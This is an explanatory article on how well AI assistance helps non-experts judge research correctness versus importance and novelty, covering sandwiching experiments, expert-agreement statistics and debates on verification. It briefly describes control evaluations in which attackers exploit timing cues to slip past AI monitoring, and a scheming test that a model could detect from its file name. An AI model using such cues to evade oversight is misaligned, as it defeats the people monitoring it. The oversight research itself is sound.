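# Assisted judging of research: correctness compared with importance and novelty

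## What is judged, by whom and with what help

In assisted judging of research, people assess scientific or technical work with help they would otherwise lack. This *assistance* may be an AI system that criticises the work, two AI systems that argue over it, a literature search, a rubric, or another rater to discuss it with. The raters of interest are mostly *non-experts*, who understand the task but do not know enough to judge the work reliably alone. A non-expert may be a first-year doctoral student or a professor from another field. AI safety researchers, who try to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, study assisted judging because people may have to supervise systems that know more than they do. Their experiments mostly test whether assistance helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. It is much less clear whether the same assistance helps people tell important research from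 trivial research.

### One proposal, four decisions

For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had an AI model write 135 research proposals. One concerns control evaluations, which test whether the monitoring around an AI model would stop the model if it tried to do damage. In these tests, the attackers read a description of the monitoring, but a model working under real monitoring would notice things the description leaves out, such as how long replies take. The proposal is to build an adjustable monitoring system around a coding task, give attackers different amounts of this extra information, and measure how much more often the better-informed ones succeed.

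Suppose the reader is a good programmer who has never worked on AI safety and has an AI assistant and an hour to spend.

Judging *correctness* means judging whether the claims, proofs, code, data and inferences in a piece of research hold up. A proposal has no data yet, so the judge has to decide whether the planned method could support the planned conclusion. Suppose a programmer is judging a proposed experiment that tests whether attackers do better when they have more information. If the better-informed attackers also get longer instructions or more attempts, nobody could tell which difference helped them. An assistant can explain the unfamiliar terms and point out that the comparison changes two things at once, and the programmer can check that complaint against the text.

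*Novelty*, or originality, is how far the work differs from what was already known. A literature search helps a good deal in judging it, because someone may have run the experiment already. The programmer still has to decide whether an earlier paper on a related question leaves anything worth finding out.

*Importance*, which reviewers also call significance, is how much a result or question matters to a field or to the world if the work is correct. Suppose the experiment runs perfectly and shows that response times help attackers. That result matters if AI companies will rely on this sort of monitoring and future models will attend to timing, but much less otherwise. Reviewers can't settle either point by rereading the proposal.

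The last thing to judge is *direction*, or whether a line of work is worth pursuing compared with the alternatives. A flawless proposal on a serious problem can still lose to another that needs the same people. Baig and colleagues derived their set from human-written proposals that each called for one or two researchers for about four months, with a computing budget of $15,000 a month.

*Research taste* is the ability to judge importance, novelty and direction well, especially before results are in. The topic page *Research Taste* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, calls it "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". For testing, "ability" is the better term because an intuition can be strong but wrong.

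Reviewers have usually combined these judgements in one overall score. The 2023 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a large meeting on language technology, asked for two instead, after complaints that reviewers were rejecting solid work as unsurprising or too niche. One score was for soundness and the other for how exciting the reviewer personally found the paper. *ACL 2023 Acceptance Recommendations* gives the organisers' reasons. They thought that reviewers with enough expertise could estimate soundness more objectively, while excitement would inevitably reflect a reviewer's own research agenda, sense of what is new and hope of using the result. They advised authors to spend their replies on soundness, because trying to argue reviewers out of their tastes might not be very productive. The organisers presented no measurements to support the new form, and they admitted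 that some reviewers might read "soundness" as clarity. Still, the split is close to the one between correctness and the other three judgements.

### Volume, scarce experts and cheap labels

AI systems can now do some kinds of research quickly and in parallel. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) set nine AI agents to work on the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. The agents worked a combined 800 hours over five days, at about $22 an hour, and far outperformed existing methods that two of the researchers had spent a week tuning. The problem came with a numerical score, so nobody had to judge whether the agents' ideas were good. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from coming up with ideas and carrying them out to designing the evaluations.

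Ordinary scholarship has a cruder version of the same problem. arXiv, the largest server for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, has limited how much each person may submit. Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, gives the limit as two papers a month, and Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, discusses it in the context of a rise in low-quality output made with AI. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about double the previous year's number, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people. Verma observes that the surge coincides with better language models, though this does not show that the models caused it. Verma also points out that graduate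 students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the world's peer reviewing, so it is already normal for people below senior rank to judge research.

The shortage of experts is worse in a young field. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, notes that alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, has few experts who could give feedback to an AI system learning to do it. Experts give this feedback as labels, which are recorded verdicts such as "proposal A is better than proposal B". Developers can train a system to produce work that earns good labels, or use the labels to choose among its outputs without training it.

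In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026), who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, concedes that research taste could become a bottleneck because nobody knows how to evaluate it reliably, but adds that decisions of taste currently take up only a small fraction of the time spent on alignment research. Leike suggests building training data aimed at taste. If that fails, models could try a great many things and someone could filter the findings for interesting ones afterwards. But the filtering still needs a judge who can tell which findings are interesting, so this mostly postpones the difficulty. Baig and colleagues hope that a model able to predict experts' preferences could stand in for their feedback, but testing such a model also requires a set of expert preferences.

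If senior researchers cannot supply enough labels, junior researchers with assistance are an obvious next source. Bad labels would do more damage in training than in an ordinary survey. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that training on human approval concentrates a system's errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. By this argument, training on labels from a rater who mistakes fashionable proposals for important ones would produce a system that writes fashionable proposals.

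### The sandwiching design

Experimenters can test whether assistance makes a non-expert's labels good enough if they have better labels to compare them with. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed the standard design, which "sandwiches" an AI model between people who are less capable than the model at some task and people who are more capable. The aim is to find out how the less capable group could reproduce the more capable group's judgements. In one of Cotra's examples, experts in physics or economics train a model to answer long questions in their subject, and people who know very little of the subject then try to train it equally well. Cotra expected the help to come from models that explain terms or summarise papers, from splitting a problem among many people, and from better training of the raters.

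Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into an experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. *Scalable oversight* means supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors.

1. The experimenters choose a task on which the model knows more than a typical person but is less reliable than an expert.
2. Non-experts attempt the task alone, which gives the unaided score.
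3. Non-experts attempt it with assistance. They may question the model however they like, but they get nothing from the experts, not even something the experts wrote earlier. They stop when they believe that they have the right answer.
4. The experts arrive at the end and score the result.

If the score is poor, the experimenters change the form of assistance and repeat the process. They ultimately want a method that works on the first attempt without step 4, because nobody will be able to carry out that step once a system surpasses every expert. This is why they are strict about keeping experts away. In the comments on the original post, Cotra agreed that no data from the experts should enter the training and regretted not having stressed this more.

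Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways. Their participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and multiple-choice questions with known answers replaced the experts. Participants answered the assisted questions before the unaided ones, so that any benefit from practice would count against the assistance. Assistance still helped considerably. From each group of five, they excluded one participant who had done better alone than the model did. They acknowledge that this biases the sample, but the exclusion follows from the definition of "non-expert", which describes a person's relation to a task. A time limit can make a competent reader a non-expert, as in one of their two tasks, which gave participants five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story.

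The usual summary of such an experiment is the *share of the gap closed*:

share of the gap closed = (assisted score − unaided score) ÷ (expert score − unaided score)

If non-experts get 50% of the answers right alone and 65% with assistance, and experts get 80%, assistance has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, closing half the gap. A result of 0 means assistance had no effect, and a negative result means it made performance worse. Wen and colleagues scored their agents on the same principle, using a weak model's performance as the floor and the performance of a strong model trained on true answers as the ceiling. In an August 2026 report on AI agents as alignment researchers, Anthropic instead uses perfect performance as the ceiling, which makes any given gain look smaller.

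The fraction does not show how large the gap is. Scores of 78%, 79% and 80% also give one half, and on a test of 100 questions half the gap is one question. The expert scores used as the ceiling also need scrutiny, because Bowman and colleagues had no expert panel of their own and took these scores from published estimates.

### What stands in for the right answer

Every score in the formula requires a standard. The cleanest is an *answer key*, a record of right answers that does not depend on the raters being tested. Multiple-choice questions have answer keys, as do proofs in which an experimenter has planted an error.

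Where no answer key exists, a study can instead use an *expert label*, which is an expert's verdict treated as correct. Baig and colleagues did this with ten AI safety researchers, who scored the model-written proposals. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience, so some would count as non-experts in another study.

An *outcome label* is based on a later event, such as the result of an experiment or a count of citations. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) rank papers by citation velocity, the slope of a line fitted to a paper's citations over time. This needs no expert, and they consider it a decent measure of how far a paper advanced its field. They also say that it favours improvements to algorithms that many others can reuse, so a paper that changes how a few people think may score badly. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems whose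 solutions appeared after an AI model's training data ends, since that data cannot contain the answer. An experimental result of that kind can show that an idea worked, but it does not settle whether the idea was worth trying.

The experts' consistency limits how good their labels can be, and researchers measure it in two ways. The *agreement rate* is how often two raters give the same verdict. It is simple but easy to misread, because people who guess also agree some of the time. If two reviewers each reject 90% of papers at random, they will agree on 82% of them. *Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this by comparing the raters' actual disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 at chance level, so the two random reviewers would score about 0. For ratings on a scale, it can also treat 1 versus 5 as a larger disagreement than 3 versus 4.

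Neither figure shows that the raters are right. Bowkis and colleagues note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a nonexistent medium that was supposed to carry light waves. A panel of experts from that time would have had a high alpha when rating the importance of studying it.

### Fuzzy tasks, and why the design does not transfer as it stands

Cotra intended sandwiching for *fuzzy tasks*, a term whose meaning has since shifted. In the 2021 post, a task is fuzzy if no simple, automatic signal is adequate for training a model on it. Bowkis and colleagues define a fuzzy task more narrowly, as one that lacks clear criteria for success and about which reasonable experts may disagree. The later definition is the useful one for judging research. Medical advice is fuzzy in Cotra's sense, but one commenter on the post noted that people hardly disagree about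 the standards for judging it. The same is true of translating French or writing a short program. Sandwiching was developed on tasks where experts mostly agree.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task *hard to supervise* only if human judgement on it is systematically flawed, and they include steering the direction of a body of research. Correctness can also be hard to supervise. Carlsmith distinguishes research that aims to raise a number, normal science with its experiments and proofs, and conceptual work that people can check only by thinking about it. For conceptual work, there may be no answer key even for whether an argument is valid. Judging novelty involves both a question of fact, whether an earlier paper exists, and a question of judgement, whether the difference from it matters.

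Sandwiching cannot be applied unchanged to importance and novelty, because they usually have no answer key. The trouble starts at step 4. If one senior researcher thinks the monitoring proposal excellent and another thinks it pointless, a non-expert who calls it excellent has narrowed the gap or widened it depending on who does the scoring. The ceiling is also lower, because the expert score can only be the rate at which experts agree with each other. If they agree on 60% of choices between two proposals, and guessing would give 50%, the whole gap is ten points. Closing half of it means gaining five points, and on a test of 100 pairs chance alone commonly moves a score by that much. An experimenter can add more pairs or keep only those on which the experts are confident, but the second option leaves out the disputed cases, for which a judge would be most useful. A non-expert who disagrees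 with the panel may be wrong, or may be right before the panel is, and only a later outcome could show which.

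## Theoretical reasons why help with checking may or may not carry over

### How pointing to a flaw helps

Assistance with correctness works mainly by pointing out possible errors for a person to check. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives the example of a language model that writes an entire code base. People are not good at finding every bug in a code base, but if a second model points out a possible bug, a person can decide much more easily whether it is one. The assistant takes over the search, which is longer and requires more skill than confirming a bug. The rater still checks each reported bug, and so does not have to trust the assistant. If a report is a false alarm, the rater loses only the time it takes to dismiss it.

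Bowkis and colleagues describe an error that fits this pattern well. An AI agent builds a test of whether a model is scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective, and names the file scheming_test.py. The name could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Human researchers are unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer may never think to check file names, but anyone who hears of the mistake understands it at once.

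*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives examples of tasks that are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku puzzle takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check, and a site like Instagram takes a team years to write, although anyone can quickly see whether it works. The website is the weaker example, because seeing that the pages load does not rule out a security hole. Ruling out faults means checking every part of the site, while a single example is enough to show that a fault exists. For the same reason, an assistant that finds nothing wrong has helped only if it would probably have found a fault had there been one.

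Pointing out a flaw therefore helps only when the flaw has a specific location, the rater can recognise it once shown, and it is serious enough to settle the verdict. A false step in a proof usually meets all three conditions, but experts sometimes reject a result as incorrect without finding such a flaw. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) recalls experiments that Lord Rayleigh published in 1947, which seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing implausibly large energies to a metal wire. The physicists Polanyi asked could not find fault with the experiment, yet none of them believed it or thought it worth repeating. Polanyi concluded that they had missed nothing. They had judged the result against everything else they knew. A non-expert using an assistant to search for errors would have found none.

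### Taking the other judgements apart

A search can refute a claim of novelty but can't prove it. "Nobody has run this experiment" is a claim about every earlier paper, so one counterexample refutes it, and an assistant can point to that paper for the rater to read. Suppose half of all proposals have a precedent, and a search finds an existing precedent four times in five. After an empty search, the chance that a precedent exists is still 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. A better search lowers this chance, but the rater still has to know how good the search was, which depends on factors such as whether earlier authors used other words for the same idea.

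The rater must then decide whether the difference from earlier work is significant. Polanyi measures originality by how much a discovery should surprise scientists, much as patent offices consider whether an invention would surprise people who know the trade. A newcomer to the field lacks the expectations that would make a discovery surprising. The assistant can report that a specialist would be surprised, but the rater has no easy way to confirm this.

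Judging importance requires forecasting what will follow if the work is correct, and weighing values. Well-informed people get the forecast badly wrong. When asked on a BBC programme in January 1945, neither Polanyi nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for relativity. Einstein had published the theory forty years earlier, and the first atomic bomb was a few months away. Some of what they lacked was information, which an assistant might supply in a less secret case. But Polanyi adds that Einstein could not have foreseen the bomb when he began, because a dozen or more major discoveries had yet to be made.

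The weighing is different, because two people can agree on every forecast and still disagree about which proposal is better. Suppose proposal A has a 10% chance of changing its field and proposal B has an 80% chance of a modest, useful result. A judge who thinks a changed field is worth ten modest results scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.8. A judge who thinks it is worth five scores A at 0.5 and prefers B. Neither has made a mistake that an assistant could point to. Polanyi's account of scientific value combines accuracy, importance to the system of theory and the intrinsic interest of the subject, but it doesn't specify how much of one makup for a lack of another. He remarks only that physics makes up in accuracy and scope for its dull subject matter, while biology makes up in interest for being less accurate and narrower in scope.

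Judging a research direction also means comparing it with work that nobody has done. If two projects need the same people, a judge has to forecast both, but usually only one will happen, so no later event can settle the comparison. The judge also has to forecast how hard each problem will be, which even specialists struggle to do. Two theoretical computer scientists, Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, share the blog Computational Complexity. In its post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine" that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. A few days earlier, Gasarch had written about matrix multiplication. In October 2026 OpenAI had shown that the number of steps need grow no faster than about the 2.25th power of the matrix's size. Gasarch had planned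 to suspect that this was the best possible result if nobody improved on it for a while, but he had never considered that someone might prove that it was. Within about five weeks OpenAI had proved it for arithmetic circuits, which work by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing.

The value of a project also depends on who else is working on it. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), observes that a mere rumour of work on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to finish it before the original project has reached its full potential. Tao fears that researchers may stop sharing promising directions in response, which would do the field lasting damage. A correct solution might then leave the field worse off than a slower route to it would have, and checking the solution for errors would not reveal this harm.

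Groups of experts do not necessarily do better at choosing research directions. In 1945 the British body that distributed university funding asked the Royal Society to list scientific subjects that deserved preference because others were crowding them out. Polanyi helped draw up the list for chemistry and found the result vague and trivial. The official who had signed the request called the committees' reports "rather disappointing". Polanyi was not impartial, since he opposed central planning of science and had objected to the exercise from the beginning, but the official had wanted it to succeed.

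### Shared standards and different verdicts

Assistance could fix disagreement about importance that comes from carelessness, but Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, thought that much of the disagreement would remain even if experts were perfectly careful. Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, lists five standards by which scientists judge a theory: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness in new findings. He accepts that scientists share these standards, but each is imprecise and they conflict with one another.

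Chemists once had to choose between the oxygen theory of burning and the older theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning supposedly released. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of materials before and after a reaction. The phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble each other much more than the ores they come from, which the oxygen theory could not. Each theory was more accurate in some area, so chemists had to decide which area mattered more. In astronomy, Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's in that it explained the broad pattern of each planet's motion with one circle instead of two. But calculating a planet's position on a given night took about the same amount of work in either system.

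An assistant could correct an astronomer who believed that Copernicus had made the calculations shorter, but it could not show the astronomer which kind of simplicity to care about. Kuhn was writing about finished theories with centuries of observations behind them. A judge of research proposals has less to go on, and must rely almost entirely on forecasts to assess fruitfulness, the standard closest to importance.

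A rubric that adds up points makes verdicts more uniform, but only because whoever wrote it has already decided how to weigh the criteria. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* discusses an argument by the philosopher Samir Okasha, based on a theorem that Kenneth Arrow proved about voting. If each criterion provides only a ranking of the candidates, no rule for merging the rankings into one overall ranking satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. The rubric avoids this problem by assuming that a point of novelty is worth some fixed number of points of significance.

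Some disagreement may be useful. The course handout *6 Models Discussion* quotes Kuhn's view that science needs "a decision process which permits rational men to disagree". New theories need a few people to work on them before the evidence is in, and nobody would do so if everyone applied the same formula. Polanyi describes a similar tension, in which the demand for plausibility and value pushes scientists to conform while the reward for originality encourages them to dissent. A set of expert labels that allows only one verdict on each proposal loses some of this useful disagreement.

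Polanyi also explains how scientists reach as much agreement as they do. Each scientist understands only a tiny fraction of science but can judge some neighbouring fields, and these overlaps form chains that carry common standards from astronomy to medicine. This slightly favours assisted judging, because a non-expert from a neighbouring field already has part of the competence. But Polanyi also claims that no one can state the methods of science explicitly, so they pass from master to apprentice like an art. If so, an assistant can't explain them to a rater in an hour. A model trained on thousands of expert verdicts might learn some of the art, but the rater would then be deferring to the model, because there would be no short argument to check.

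### Missing background, and the ease of evaluating

The best reason to expect help with checking to carry over somewhat is that assistants also supply background knowledge. The programmer judging the monitoring proposal may not know whether AI companies use such monitoring or whether anybody has studied response times. A good assistant can answer both questions in a minute. Much of the difference between a first-year student and a professor is this kind of knowledge, and the forecasting half of judging importance depends on it.

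Background can only remove disagreement that comes from ignorance, and Kuhn's chemists disagreed despite knowing the same facts. Someone also has to choose which facts to include. Bowkis and colleagues consider having an AI agent pick out a few key papers so that people need not digest hundreds, but they point out that people then have to trust the agent's judgement of which papers are most important. The same problem arises in a briefing on a single proposal. If an assistant mentions three companies that use a monitoring method but leaves out the two that dropped it, it has largely decided the verdict, even though every sentence it wrote is true.

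The other argument for transfer is that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that people could not verify an AI system's contributions to alignment research. Christiano wrote that in research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". The claim is plausible well outside mathematics. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can often recognise an important new idea that they could not have come up with themselves.

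But Christiano claims only that research is easier to assess than to produce, and it may still be too hard for a non-expert to assess. A paper that took two years to write and would take two weeks to assess fits his claim, but a rater with an hour could not assess it properly. The mediocre computer scientist also has relevant expertise, having spent years among people who argue about which ideas matter. Christiano made the point in a list of disagreements that he described as mostly stated without argument. In the same post he says that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because researchers drift towards whatever is most tractable. He is fairly confident that people can verify research, but much less impressed by how a field of specialists chooses its direction.

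John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, rejects the general claim in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). Wentworth argues that thorough research into a randomly chosen household item, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, would usually reveal defects that make the owner's life worse and would have been worth paying to remove. Buyers do not know what to pay attention to, so manufacturers have no reason to fix the defects. Wentworth expects people who delegate alignment research to AI systems to be in the same position as these buyers.

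The household example is a weaker argument against assistance than it seems. Wentworth learned of the defects by looking into the products, and a knowledgeable friend could presumably have pointed them out in the shop, which is the kind of help a buyer needs when they don't know where to look. One reader also reported the opposite experience, in which learning more about a popular product mostly revealed good features they had missed.

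Wentworth's discussion of refrigerators in the comments is harder to answer. Suppose an AI system gives a buyer a purported mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator is the best one by the buyer's own long-term values. To check the proof, the buyer would have to tell correct assumptions about those values from incorrect ones, and people do not understand their own values well enough to do that. An assistant can point out that the proof assumes the buyer cares little about noise, but this does not help if the buyer does not know whether that is true. Judging importance on behalf of a field is at least as hard, since the field's members do not share one set of values.

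Wentworth also argues that correctness can be hard to judge, because a single biology paper may not contain enough information to show whether its result is right, however carefully anyone reads it. An assistant can help by finding replications, if there are any. We therefore can't simply class correctness as easy to judge and importance and novelty as hard, but when correctness is hard to judge, more data will usually settle it eventually.

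Christiano's side usually answers that obscure work should be sent back. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will. A customer can avoid this problem by accepting only programs that obviously stop. The same policy works well for proofs and code, because an author can usually add explanation until the reader is satisfied. If judges applied it to importance, they would accept only proposals whose importance a non-expert can see, so they would reject the early work on relativity along with many worthless proposals.

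### Errors that survive the reviewer

Christiano and Wentworth mostly argue about how hard it is to judge one piece of work. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, ask what happens after a system has learned from such judgements. They begin by contrasting fuzzy tasks with *crisp* ones, such as proving a theorem, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree. On fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the rest.

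Selection alone can produce the effect. Suppose that of 100 bad proposals, 60 have a faulty method and 40 have a sound method but address an unimportant question. Reviewers catch 90% of the faulty methods and 10% of the unimportant questions. Six proposals with faulty methods and 36 with unimportant questions survive, so the share of bad proposals with unimportant questions rises from 40% before review to 86% after it. If the reviewers had an assistant that found every faulty method and did nothing else, only 36 bad proposals would survive, but all of them would address unimportant questions. A developer who trained a system on those approvals would be teaching it to value a sound method regardless of whether the question matters.

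The effect depends on the bias being systematic, because a developer could average out reviewers' random mistakes about importance by collecting more labels. As evidence of systematic bias, Bowkis and colleagues cite whole fields in the history of science that rejected well-supported ideas or spent enormous effort on unproductive ones. They grant that science has progressed anyway, because later work exposes earlier misjudgements. That correction is slower where hypotheses are hard to test, and they think alignment research cannot rely on it, since an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone noticed the error. The argument is less alarming for most other research, where funding the wrong proposals for some years wastes money and time.

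They also doubt that breaking a judgement into smaller ones will solve the problem. Debate between AI systems and similar methods are meant to reduce a hard question to parts that a person can check. In a safety assessment, one part might be how relevant a certain experiment is to whether the next model schemes. This question is smaller, but it is still about importance, and experts may disagree on it. Existing methods rely on one person being able to give a clear and correct answer to every part.

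A reviewer can check each part of the evidence correctly and still be far too confident after combining the parts. For example, ten papers may each give some evidence that a model is safe, but if all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

Assistance could still help. Bowkis and colleagues say that decomposition is useful whenever each part is easier to judge than the whole, and that how often this holds in alignment research is an open question. They also mention simpler improvements, such as choosing and training judges carefully, making AI agents flag their main decisions, and structured discussion among reviewers. They expect these to fall short because human judgement is itself limited. They don't estimate how far short, but they propose measuring the benefit with experiments that amount to sandwiching.

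### A proof that needs no reviewer

The limiting case is an assistant that never makes a mistake about correctness. Mathematics now has something close to this in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof by its AI model Claude of a statement called VP ≠ VNP.

The statement concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows *a, b* and *c, d*, the determinant is *ad − bc* and the permanent is *ad + bc*. Larger tables follow the same pattern, with many more terms. Computers can find determinants quickly, but nobody knew a fast way to find permanents. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no fast method exists, at least among those that only add and multiply. The proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to find the permanent of a table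 with *n* rows must grow at least as fast as 2 raised to a constant times (log *n*)^(4/3), which eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*.

The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), reports that the proof takes up 70 pages of paper and 73,000 lines of Lean. It explains that Lean confirms that each step follows, so people only have to check that the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper, with the same definitions and no extra assumptions. Someone who knows the subject can do this by reading the definitions and the final statement, without following the proof. OpenAI published a proof by a different route less than four hours later. A reader who cannot follow either proof can therefore be about as sure of the result as a specialist.

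Checking a proof in Lean does not show whether the theorem matters, since Lean would accept 73,000 lines about a question that interests nobody in the same way. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow calls the theorem "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". His reasons come from outside the proof. Valiant had shown that computing permanents is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and a later theorem reduced a whole hierarchy of other problems to the same task. Specialists had long regarded VP ≠ VNP as a major step towards proving that some computations are unavoidably slow. Fortnow qualifies his praise because the new technique does not reach the full power of computation and leaves P versus NP far out of reach.

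With an ordinary AI assistant, the lay reader could find all this out in ten minutes and would rank the theorem correctly. This kind of transfer consists of looking up a verdict that experts had already reached. Valiant posed the problem 47 years before it was solved, so several generations of specialists had time to decide how important an answer would be. A newly written research proposal has no such record. Even for VP ≠ VNP, the record is limited. A long-running programme had tried to separate the permanent from the determinant using algebraic geometry, and the new proof uses essentially none. Fortnow writes that he could not say what this means for the programme's future.

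The research organisation Epoch AI makes the same split in its collection of unsolved mathematical problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* provides a custom computer program for each problem that checks whether a proposed solution is right. The collection also sorts problems into tiers of significance, which are based on the opinions of mathematicians, chiefly Epoch AI's editorial board, according to its *About FrontierMath*. Fortnow also presents his ranking as an opinion. He now considers P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics, and invites readers who disagree to say so in the blog's comment section.

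### How disagreement hides a real gain

Even if assistance improves judgements of importance, an experiment could fail to detect the improvement, because it has to score people against unreliable expert labels. A simple model shows how serious this problem is.

Experts and non-experts choose the better of two proposals. Assume that for each pair there is a consensus choice, the one the expert community would settle on after enough thought, and that each expert independently picks it with probability *q*. Two experts agree if both pick it or both miss it:

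agreement rate = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

Solving for *q* gives *q* = ½ + ½√(2 × agreement rate − 1). Experts comparing research proposals have agreed at rates of 77% and 53%, which correspond to *q* of about 0.87 and 0.62.

If a non-expert matches the consensus with probability *p*, they match one expert's label with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), since the two also agree when both differ from the consensus. If assistance raises *p*, the measured score rises by only 2*q* − 1 times as much. That factor is 0.73 for the higher agreement rate and 0.24 for the lower one.

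Suppose unaided raters guess and match the consensus 50% of the time, while assisted raters match it 65% of the time. The last column below gives the number of judgements needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

| Standard used for scoring | *q* | A true gain of 15 points appears as | Judgements per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 1 | 15 points | about 170 |
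| One expert label, 77% agreement | 0.87 | 11 points | about 320 |
| One expert label, 53% agreement | 0.62 | 3.7 points | about 2,900 |

At 77% agreement, the experiment needs nearly twice as many judgements as it would with an answer key. At 53%, it needs seventeen times as many. Near 53%, the requirement is also very sensitive to the agreement rate. It falls to about 1,700 judgements at 55% and rises to about 8,700 at 51%, so an experimenter who has measured agreement on a few dozen pairs can't plan the study with any confidence. At 50%, the labels carry no information, so no number of judgements is enough.

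Asking three experts about each pair and taking the majority helps somewhat. With *q* at 0.62, the majority matches the consensus 68% of the time, and each group needs about 1,340 judgements instead of 2,900. If both groups judge the same pairs, the experts must provide roughly 4,000 labels instead of 2,900. This saves non-experts' time but uses more of the experts' time, which is scarcer.

The model optimistically assumes that all pairs are equally difficult, that judgements are independent, and that experts err independently. In practice, fifty verdicts from one person provide less information than fifty verdicts from fifty people. And if experts follow the same fashion, they will agree often and *q* will look high, but the experiment will give a precise measure of how well assistance helps people follow that fashion.

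Above all, the model assumes that a consensus exists. Suppose instead that experts belong to two equally large schools. Experts in the same school always agree, and experts in different schools agree only at the chance rate of 50%. Two experts picked at random then agree 75% of the time, close to the better of the two rates above, and the formula gives *q* as 0.85. Now suppose that assistance turns every non-expert into a perfect follower of one school. They would match a randomly chosen expert 75% of the time, and the model would imply that they pick the consensus choice on 85% of pairs, even though no consensus exists.

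## Controlled experiments with assisted judges

Most experimenters have tested assisted judges on questions with an answer key, which avoids the problems with expert labels. Their participants have answered exam questions, looked for bugs in code and decided whether claims about COVID-19 were true. The first results were encouraging. Later experimenters compared assisted judges with someone who accepts everything the AI system says, and the judges did not always do better.

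### Chatting with an unreliable model

In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants could question a chatbot freely before choosing among four answers. On exam questions from high-school to professional level, they got 57% right alone and 75% with the chatbot. The chatbot alone scored 57%, or 66% with the best prompting the experimenters tried. On the long stories with a five-minute limit, participants improved from 49% to 77% with the chatbot, which scored between 59% and 67% alone. Published estimates put experts at 90% on the exam questions and 94% on the stories, so assistance closed 55% and 63% of the gap between unassisted participants and experts.

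Participants found ways to catch the chatbot's mistakes. They cleared its memory and asked again, or asked whether each option was true or false separately to see if it contradicted itself. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and looked it up. Participants still trusted the chatbot too much. When their pooled vote on an exam question was as confident as the interface allowed, nominally 99%, it was right 81% of the time. The experimenters also revealed the correct answer after each question, so participants could learn which checks worked, but nobody supervising a system on unsolved problems would have that feedback.

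In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data and suggested a simpler explanation for the gain on exam questions. Participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. Conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 turns, and those that ended in a wrong one averaged 5.6. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examining the chatbot had produced the gain, we might expect longer conversations to end in right answers more often. The evidence is only a correlation, since hard questions lead to both long conversations and wrong answers.

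Some arithmetic makes the explanation more plausible. A participant who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score 57% alone, as the real participants did. If they accept the chatbot's answer whenever they do not know, and it is right 57% of the time on those questions too, they will score 76%, almost exactly the assisted result, without evaluating anything the chatbot said. The same calculation for the stories gives 72%, somewhat below the participants' 77%, so looking up quotations may have helped there. Recchia and colleagues found no link between turns and accuracy on the stories.

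A person who supplies knowledge to a model is useful only while the model lacks that knowledge. A junior researcher judging a paper in an unfamiliar field may have very little to add.

### Critics for summaries and code

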